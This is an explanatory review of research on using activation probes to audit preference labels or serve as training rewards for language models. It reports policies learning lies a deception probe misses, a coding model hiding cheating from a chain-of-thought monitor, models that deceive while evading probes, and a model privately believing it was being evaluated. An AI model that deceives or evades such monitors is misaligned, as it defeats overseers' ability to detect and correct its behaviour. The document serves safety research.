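The more surprising result came from a probe trained on other data, which at a detection rate of 99% also flagged about half of the truthful responses. If flags on the two responses in a pair are independent, SOLiD-Defer would then mislabel about 31% of comparisons, mostly because both responses are flagged and the label is chosen at random. The standard method mislabels as many at a detection rate of 70%, when most of the 8-billion-parameter policy's responses were lies. Yet SOLiD-Defer with this probe led to about as few undetected lies as the standard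 method with the same probe. Which comparisons are mislabeled thus seems to matter more than how many, because random labels add noise but do not consistently reward any kind of lie. The researchers suggest another possible reason, which they did not test, that clearly honest responses may get higher scores than ambiguous ones, so the policy learns to be clear.

An ordinary audit still needs experts. Every pair in DolusChat contains one truthful and one deceptive response, so rejecting a flagged response usually means choosing the truthful one. Pairs in real preference data may not be split this way.

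### Detectors on unfamiliar data

The high detection rates in these experiments depend on a close match between the examples used to train the probe and the data it is meant to check. A developer may have no examples of known lies for a new task, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained probes on two other datasets and applied them to DolusChat. One was MASK, in which instructions put a model under pressure to lie, and the other was a set of 612 simple true and false statements. The resulting policies were about as honest as with the original probe, but the number of false alarms grew. With thresholds set to catch 90% of lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues report these false positive rates:

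| Model | Probe trained on DolusChat | Probe trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (70 billion parameters) | 0.3% | 3.7% to 14% |
| Qwen (32 billion parameters) | 1.9% | 43% to 67% |

If 10% of responses were lies, experts using the original Qwen probe would have to judge about 11% of all responses. With the transferred probes, they would have to judge 48% to 69%, and most of the flagged responses would be truthful, so the probes would save little work.

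How well a probe works depends on which model wrote the text, as well as on the text's subject. A probe trained on responses by other companies' models did badly on the Llama model's own responses. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it flagged more than half of the truthful responses at high detection rates. Training the probe on the model's own responses largely solved this, so an auditor should take the probe's training examples from the same source as the preference data.

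Even a matching probe may catch only the lies a model is instructed to tell. The researchers collected a model's own lies mostly by instructing it to deceive, but it sometimes deceived without being told to. The probe separated the instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that the uninstructed lies are subtle, and that some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful responses. Some may therefore be borderline cases that the judge misclassified.

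But subtle lies are also the most likely to fool a rater. At a detection rate of 9%, SOLiD's formula implies that lies would win about 68% of comparisons. DPO would then offer little protection, because most labels would favour the lie even if training could identify the blind spot.

Other evidence suggests that high detection rates are hard to achieve outside the laboratory. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models themselves had told. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely outperformed a language model prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often outperformed the detectors. However, these detectors are fine-tuned models and not necessarily linear probes.

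### How far the setting resembles real preference data

Both papers simulate their raters with a fixed rule. Real raters prefer some undetected lies more often than others, and they also judge clarity, relevance and tone. Cundy and Gleave note that cheap raters are useful because they can tell a better honest answer from a worse one, which DolusChat doesn't measure. So the experiments can't show whether a model trained with SOLiD still learns the other qualities that raters prefer.

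Every comparison in the experiments also pairs a truthful response with a lie. In most real comparisons, both responses are honest or both contain some error. Evasion could be less likely with real data, because the reward model would be trained on fewer unflagged lies. Auditing would also take more work for each error found, since more of the flags would be false positives. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

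The lies are unusual because anyone who reads the whole conversation can spot them. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the setting somewhat contrived, and that a monitor reading the text would do better than a probe. Probes should be most useful where the model has information that the monitor lacks, but neither paper tests that case. DolusChat also contains no sincere mistakes, which a deception probe would probably miss.

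Neither paper studies reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Monitors could read this text, but its length may make deception harder to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues also limited how far their policies could move from the starting model, to twice the distance reported for the final training run of Olmo 3. More aggressive training could move a policy further and find more of the detector's mistakes.

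### A probe that chooses the preferred response

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested a simpler setup in which a probe, rather than simulated raters, supplied all the labels. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, respond to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset. They trained the probe on 500 of the model's responses, after a text classifier had marked the toxic ones.

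The model then wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. For each comment, the response the probe scored as least toxic became the chosen one, and the one it scored as most toxic became the rejected one. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they trained another copy on pairs the text classifier selected, and a third on pairs selected by the average score of ten probes. In the table, an AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

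| Source of the labels | Toxic responses after training | AUROC of probes not used in training | AUROC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The original model's rate was 23%, so the probes' labels worked, though less well than the classifier's. The difference is small, at three or four responses out of 100. The comparison also favours the classifier, because it decided which responses counted as toxic in the final test.

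The probes still worked after training. The single probe that had chosen the labels reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the trained model, and independent probes did nearly as well. Surprisingly, they worked better than on the model trained with the classifier's labels, which no probe had influenced. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's choices favors keeping the features that the probe reads, because the model needs them to tell chosen from rejected responses. This is plausible, but they ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy. If the AUROC figures come from the same 100 responses, each depends on only 11 to 15 toxic ones.

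They also tried using the probe's score as a direct penalty in supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments. The penalty reduced toxic responses only from 38% to 35%. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.97 without the penalty, while a newly trained probe still reached 0.97. This is consistent with the idea that using a probe's score only to select labels damages the probe less than using it as a direct penalty, but the difference is too small to be conclusive.

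The toxicity results agree with the lie-detector results for DPO, where the policy also had little opportunity to search for the detector's mistakes. But toxicity is an easy test because it is visible in the text, so a rater could have marked it. The researchers also can't tell whether training removed the model's tendency towards toxic responses or only stopped the model from writing them.

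## Auditing labels compared with rewarding a model from its internals

The lie-detector experiments show that an audit still puts some optimization pressure on its detector, because a policy can learn what the detector missed. Auditing may still be safer than an internal reward and nearly as useful, but that depends partly on what internal rewards have achieved so far.

### A penalty for flattery

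One early attempt to add a probe to the reward addressed an error that many raters share. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tried to correct reward models that had learned to favour agreement with the user. They trained a linear probe to recognise sycophantic answers from the reward model's activations, and replaced the reward r with r − λs, where s is the probe's score. They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward between answers to the same prompt.

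When trained only on questions of opinion, the probe learned to penalise all agreement, which would include agreeing that the earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions with a clear answer and counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. The dataset had about 400 examples, and the probe classified 94% of the held-out ones correctly.

They then asked a chat model to comment on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked or disliked each one, and kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments. As the number of candidates grew, the selected comments followed the user's opinion more closely when scored with UltraRM, an open reward model, and less closely when scored with the corrected reward.

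This was a mild test because Papadatos and Freedman trained no policy and only chose the best of 32 responses, which makes any given response at most 32 times as likely as before. By contrast, in the earlier example with a reward gap of 1.5, training with β at 0.1 changed the odds by a factor of more than three million.

### How RLFR turns activations into a reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes in full reinforcement learning. Its method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), trains the open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims, or hallucinations. Checking these claims usually requires a web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for every response in training. The researchers therefore had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a sample of claims and corrections, using web search for the claims. They then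 trained four probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

Training works as follows:

1. The policy writes a long answer to a factual question. One probe locates the checkable claims in it, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
2. For each flagged claim, the policy chooses in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a suitable response.
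3. A third probe scores the retractions and a fourth scores the corrections. A good correction has to identify the mistake and replace it with something true.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two other scores, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. The original Gemma model assigns both by reading the text. A correction that scores 0.9 on the probe but only 0.2 for legibility gets a reward of at most 0.18, so the policy gains little from gibberish that scores well on the probe. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers also steered the policy towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions.

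The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. The reward doesn't depend directly on the policy's own activations, so the policy can raise it only by changing what it writes.

RLFR still depends on a rater, because its probes learned to predict labels supplied by Gemini. If Gemini is consistently wrong about some kind of claim, the probes can learn the same mistake. An internal reward of this sort therefore extends a rater's judgement to many more responses. An auditor could check the labels behind it like any others, and Prasad and colleagues did check labels by hand.

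The researchers estimate that using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, roughly 90 times as much as the probes, which cost about $3,800.

### What the 58% reduction consists of

RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58% in total. The paper breaks this down into three parts, which correspond to the following numbers for every 100 hallucinations by the original model:

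| Effect | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer false claims in the first place | −10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | −35 |
| The corrections and retractions fix false claims, after subtracting new errors | −13 |
| Remaining | 42 |

Only the first effect persists when the trained model runs without probes. The others require a monitor that runs while the model writes. For the 58% result, the policy also wrote 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim, and the reward probes helped choose among them.

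Much of the reduction did not need reinforcement learning either. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the original Gemma model had a total reduction of roughly 31%. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary of the work, 24.9 points of that came from the effect of the corrections on the rest of the answer. The model apparently makes fewer false claims after a few have been corrected.

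Auditing should therefore be compared with a figure closer to 10% than to 58%, because corrected labels also act only through the trained model. The 10% was itself a side effect, since the reward was for corrections and retractions, not the original answers. Rewarding accurate answers might reduce hallucinations more, but the policy could also increase its reward by making fewer claims.

The policy became more accurate while making about as many claims. Without inserted corrections, its answers contained an average of 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 for the original model. Gemini rated the trained policy's answers better in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Nine of the ten standard benchmark scores changed by a point or less, so Goodfire's report of no loss is nearly right, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

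With corrections inserted, the monitor caught only 56% of the hallucinations, and 85% of its flags were right. The policy corrected 22% of the hallucinations the monitor caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Gemini graded the final answers with the same prompts and tools it had used to label the probes' training data, so any false claim that Gemini consistently accepts would have been missing from both the training signal and the test.

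### The same errors, replaced or audited

An invented example shows how auditing a rater's labels differs from replacing them. Suppose raters are wrong on 10% of comparisons, a detector that reads internals is also wrong on 10%, and both are wrong on 2%. The comparisons then divide like this:

| | Internals right | Internals wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 82% | 8% |
| Raters wrong | 8% | 2% |

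Training on either the raters' labels or the detector's verdicts alone leaves 10% of comparisons mislabeled. An audit sends the 16% on which the two disagree to an adjudicator. If the adjudicator is right on 90% of these, 1.6% of all comparisons stay mislabeled. The rater and the detector are both wrong on another 2%, which the audit misses, so the total is 3.6%.

The result is worse if the adjudicator shares the raters' misconceptions. Suppose the adjudicator repeats half of the raters' flagged errors, which leaves 4% of all labels wrong, and is wrong on 10% of the flagged comparisons that the raters got right, which adds 0.8%. With the 2% of unflagged errors, 6.8% of labels are wrong.

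The overlap between the two sources matters just as much. If both are wrong on a share c of comparisons, in per cent, they disagree on 20 − 2c. An adjudicator who is right 90% of the time then leaves

c + 0.1 · (20 − 2c) = 2 + 0.8c

per cent wrong. That is 2.8% if the errors are independent (c = 1), and 6.8% if c is 6, so tripling the overlap from 2% to 6% does as much damage as the biased adjudicator. If the two sources make exactly the same errors, the audit finds nothing and 10% remain.

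The example so far assumes that internals are as reliable as raters, which the probes tested on Anthropic-HH probably were not. A weaker detector makes an internal reward less accurate, whereas in an audit it sends more comparisons to the adjudicator. Suppose that internals are wrong on 30% of comparisons, raters on 10%, and both on 4%. Replacing the raters with internals would triple the number of wrong labels. An audit would reduce wrong labels from 10% to 7.2%, but the adjudicator would have to review 32% of the comparisons.

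It also makes the adjudicator's accuracy matter more. An adjudicator who is right 81% of the time, like the unaided people in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, would leave about 10.1% of the labels wrong in the second example, slightly more than before the audit. In the first example, where raters and internals are equally accurate, any adjudicator who is right more than half the time improves the labels.

### What corrected labels cannot supply

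The example counts errors on a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't show that an internal reward can also score new responses. In RLFR, the policy learns to correct mistakes in answers it has just written, and no existing dataset contains those corrections. A reward model trained on audited labels can score them too, but it has to generalise from people's comparisons of other responses, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's text grows less like the reward model's training data.

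Comparisons also carry less information about individual claims. Gemma's answers contain about 63 checkable claims each, so a label that ranks two answers doesn't show which of the roughly 126 claims determined the ranking. Correcting a wrong label improves the ranking but doesn't identify the false statement. RLFR's probes score each intervention separately, which gives the policy a much more precise signal about what to change.

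A developer can narrow this gap by auditing in rounds. After each round of training, raters compare new responses from the current policy, an auditor checks their labels, and training continues. The labels then cover the text the policy writes. However, the policy's new responses reflect what earlier audits missed, so each round puts more optimization pressure on the detector.

An audit also misses errors where the rater's label matches the model's internals. In the first example, the two match on 84% of the comparisons, and about 2.4% of those labels are wrong. A random sample of 500 of these labels would contain about 12 errors, but an adjudicator with 90% accuracy would also object to about 49 correct labels, so most of the objections would be mistaken. Finding these shared errors therefore takes both a random sample and a much more reliable check, such as careful fact-checking.

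An internal reward does no better here. If Gemini and Gemma's activations both mark a popular misconception as true, RLFR rewards the policy for changing an accurate claim to match the misconception. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a more expensive verifier when a probe's output is uncertain, which would add a kind of adjudicator to the training loop. But that verifier would not be used when the probe gives a confident score to an error it shares with the rater.

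### How much pressure each detector faces

An internal reward can make false statements that the detector misses much more common. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a policy's responses contains a kind of false statement that the detector mistakes for a true one, and that these responses score one point higher than the others. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies their odds by about 22,000, so they end up as 96% of all responses. With β at 0.5, they make up only 0.7%. The formula describes the end point of training, and a policy may stop well short of it.

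In an audit, the same blind spot affects about 20 of every 10,000 comparisons. The policy can exploit it only if raters prefer the false statements and the reward model learns the pattern from those few examples. These conditions make exploitation harder, but SOLiD showed that reward models can still learn the pattern when the detector misses enough lies.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) found that training against deception probes can produce models that still deceive but write text the probe doesn't flag, typically by including a justification for cheating. Combining sufficiently strong KL and probe penalties could keep the models honest.

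RLFR's policy shows little sign of evading the probes. As training went on, more of its corrections and retractions passed Gemini's check, which would be unlikely if it had only been learning to evade them. Prasad and colleagues conclude that correcting claims was easier for the policy to learn than evasion, but add that this could change with training longer than their 360 steps.

They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained policy. When they used the probes to select the best of 32 responses, success rates were essentially the same whether the probes read the original model's activations or the policy's. This result comes from a single training run, but it is useful because a developer then doesn't need to keep the original model running alongside the new one.

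Goodfire takes the result as evidence that training changes a model's behaviour far more easily than its representations. The experiment doesn't really test this, because the policy's own activations had no effect on its reward. Training therefore didn't reward the policy for disguising them, which may be why the probes kept working.

### The case for keeping internals out of training

Some researchers think that developers should avoid this risk altogether. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects the main arguments and quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers may train a model on its final output, but never on the process that produced it or on the techniques they use to inspect that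 process. Mowshowitz calls breaking the rule "the Most Forbidden Technique", because a model trained this way learns to defeat the tools that would reveal its misbehaviour.

The best-known evidence for this concern comes from an experiment in which OpenAI researchers penalised a coding model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written chain of thought. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

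Activation monitors become more important to developers as written reasoning becomes less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra similarly harder to monitor. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore given more priority to monitors that read activations. These monitors already run in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

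Anthropic also uses internals to examine models before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Training that taught the model to hide such beliefs could make this kind of check useless.

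Applying the strict rule to label auditing requires some inference. If an auditor flips every label that differs from a probe's prediction, the model trains on the probe's predictions, which the rule seems to forbid. If an adjudicator settles each disagreement from the text alone, the final label is a judgement of the output, which the rule allows. But the probe still determined which labels were re-judged, and in SOLiD that selection was enough for some policies to learn what the probe missed. Someone who holds the strict view would probably accept an audit only if nobody used the same probe to monitor the finished model.

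John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment, objects even to training on judgements of outputs. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his argument, such training removes visible problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, so the remaining problems are harder to find. This objection (again by inference) has some force against an audit. In the first example, an audit cuts wrong labels from 10% to 3.6%, but the share of wrong labels that can't be detected by raters or from internals rises from 20% to 56%. The number of undetectable errors stays the same, so the audit hasn't made anything worse, but a developer who sees few remaining disputes may become overconfident.

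### Research and held-out detectors

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, sees no fundamental reason to prohibit training on a model's internals while accepting training on its behaviour. He argues that all alignment training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behaviour, such as whether a response looks good to a judge. Internals might make some goals easier to specify, such as acting well for the right reasons rather than only because the model knows someone is watching. Whether training on internals is acceptable depends, he thinks, on facts that researchers have yet to establish.

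This is an argument for research, but it doesn't show that developers should already train their strongest models this way. It presumably supports experiments with label auditing, where a detector faces limited pressure and researchers can check afterwards whether it still works. SOLiD is one such experiment, and its mixed results support Nanda's point that the question has to be answered empirically.

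By August 2026, some safety researchers were defending the middle position that developers may train on some detectors as long as they hold out others to test the result. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly makes a tentative recommendation to use some measures of good behaviour in training, and treats the choice of which to reserve for evaluation as an important open problem.

A held-out detector is useful only if it fails on different cases from the detector used in training. Two probes can have different weights and still miss the same lies, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found when they trained a second probe on the same kind of examples. A better test might use a probe trained on other data, a method that describes activations in words, or a monitor that reads the text. It is still unclear how much the errors of these methods overlap.

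Label auditing seems to fit this position well, although that too is an inference. The auditor can use one set of detectors to flag labels and reserve others for the finished model. The two sets also need separate training examples. If the auditor trains both the audit probe and the final monitor on the same 500 fact-checked statements, both may miss a kind of falsehood that those statements don't include.

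### Whether a frozen probe removes the problem

Defenders of RLFR argue that a frozen probe avoids the danger behind the strict rule. The probe's score affects only which responses training reinforces, and training doesn't calculate how the policy could change its activations to raise that score. Reading the reward from a frozen copy of the model adds a safeguard, because two policies that write the same text get the same reward, even if their activations differ. Goodfire therefore argues that the policy learns to write text that scores well rather than to disguise its activations.

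Critics reply that reinforcement learning is designed to optimize rewards that supply no such gradient. If the policy writes something that fools the probe, training makes it more likely to do so again. Cundy and Gleave's policy wrote 150,000 responses during training, so a trick that appears once in 10,000 responses would turn up about 15 times even if training did not favour it. Longer training gives the policy more chances to find rarer tricks.

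The two sides are partly describing different failures. A frozen probe removes the direct incentive to hide the same behaviour behind different activations, but it doesn't prevent the policy from learning to write misleading text. The probe in SOLiD also read the original model's activations, and the policy still evaded it.

Developers could retrain the probe as the policy changes, to catch new tricks. Some researchers fear that repeated retraining would eventually produce a model whose internals no probe can read. The evidence so far is limited, but the continually updated probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* remained effective.

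The difference between RLFR and SOLiD may be due more to what else the reward favours than to the probe. In RLFR, an honest response can earn a high reward, because a policy that can't give the right answer can retract the claim instead. In SOLiD, an undetected lie scored higher than the truth, so training could push the policy towards lies that the probe would miss.

Papadatos and Freedman's penalty creates the same conflict, because it adjusts a reward that is already higher for flattery. Suppose flattery adds one point to the raters' reward and the probe subtracts two points when it detects it. Detected flattery then scores −1, an honest answer 0 and undetected flattery 1. A policy trained hard enough on this reward should learn flattery that the probe misses, whether or not the probe is frozen.

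This matters for auditing because auditors are most needed where raters consistently prefer the worse response. Defenders of frozen probes would presumably approve of an audit, since it always uses a frozen detector on fixed text. Critics would presumably answer that the policy can still exploit the reward model trained on the audited labels. An audit therefore puts less pressure on its detector than an internal reward would on the same task. But an audit of labels that favour falsehoods may still lead to more evasion than RLFR does on a task where the policy can simply retract a claim.
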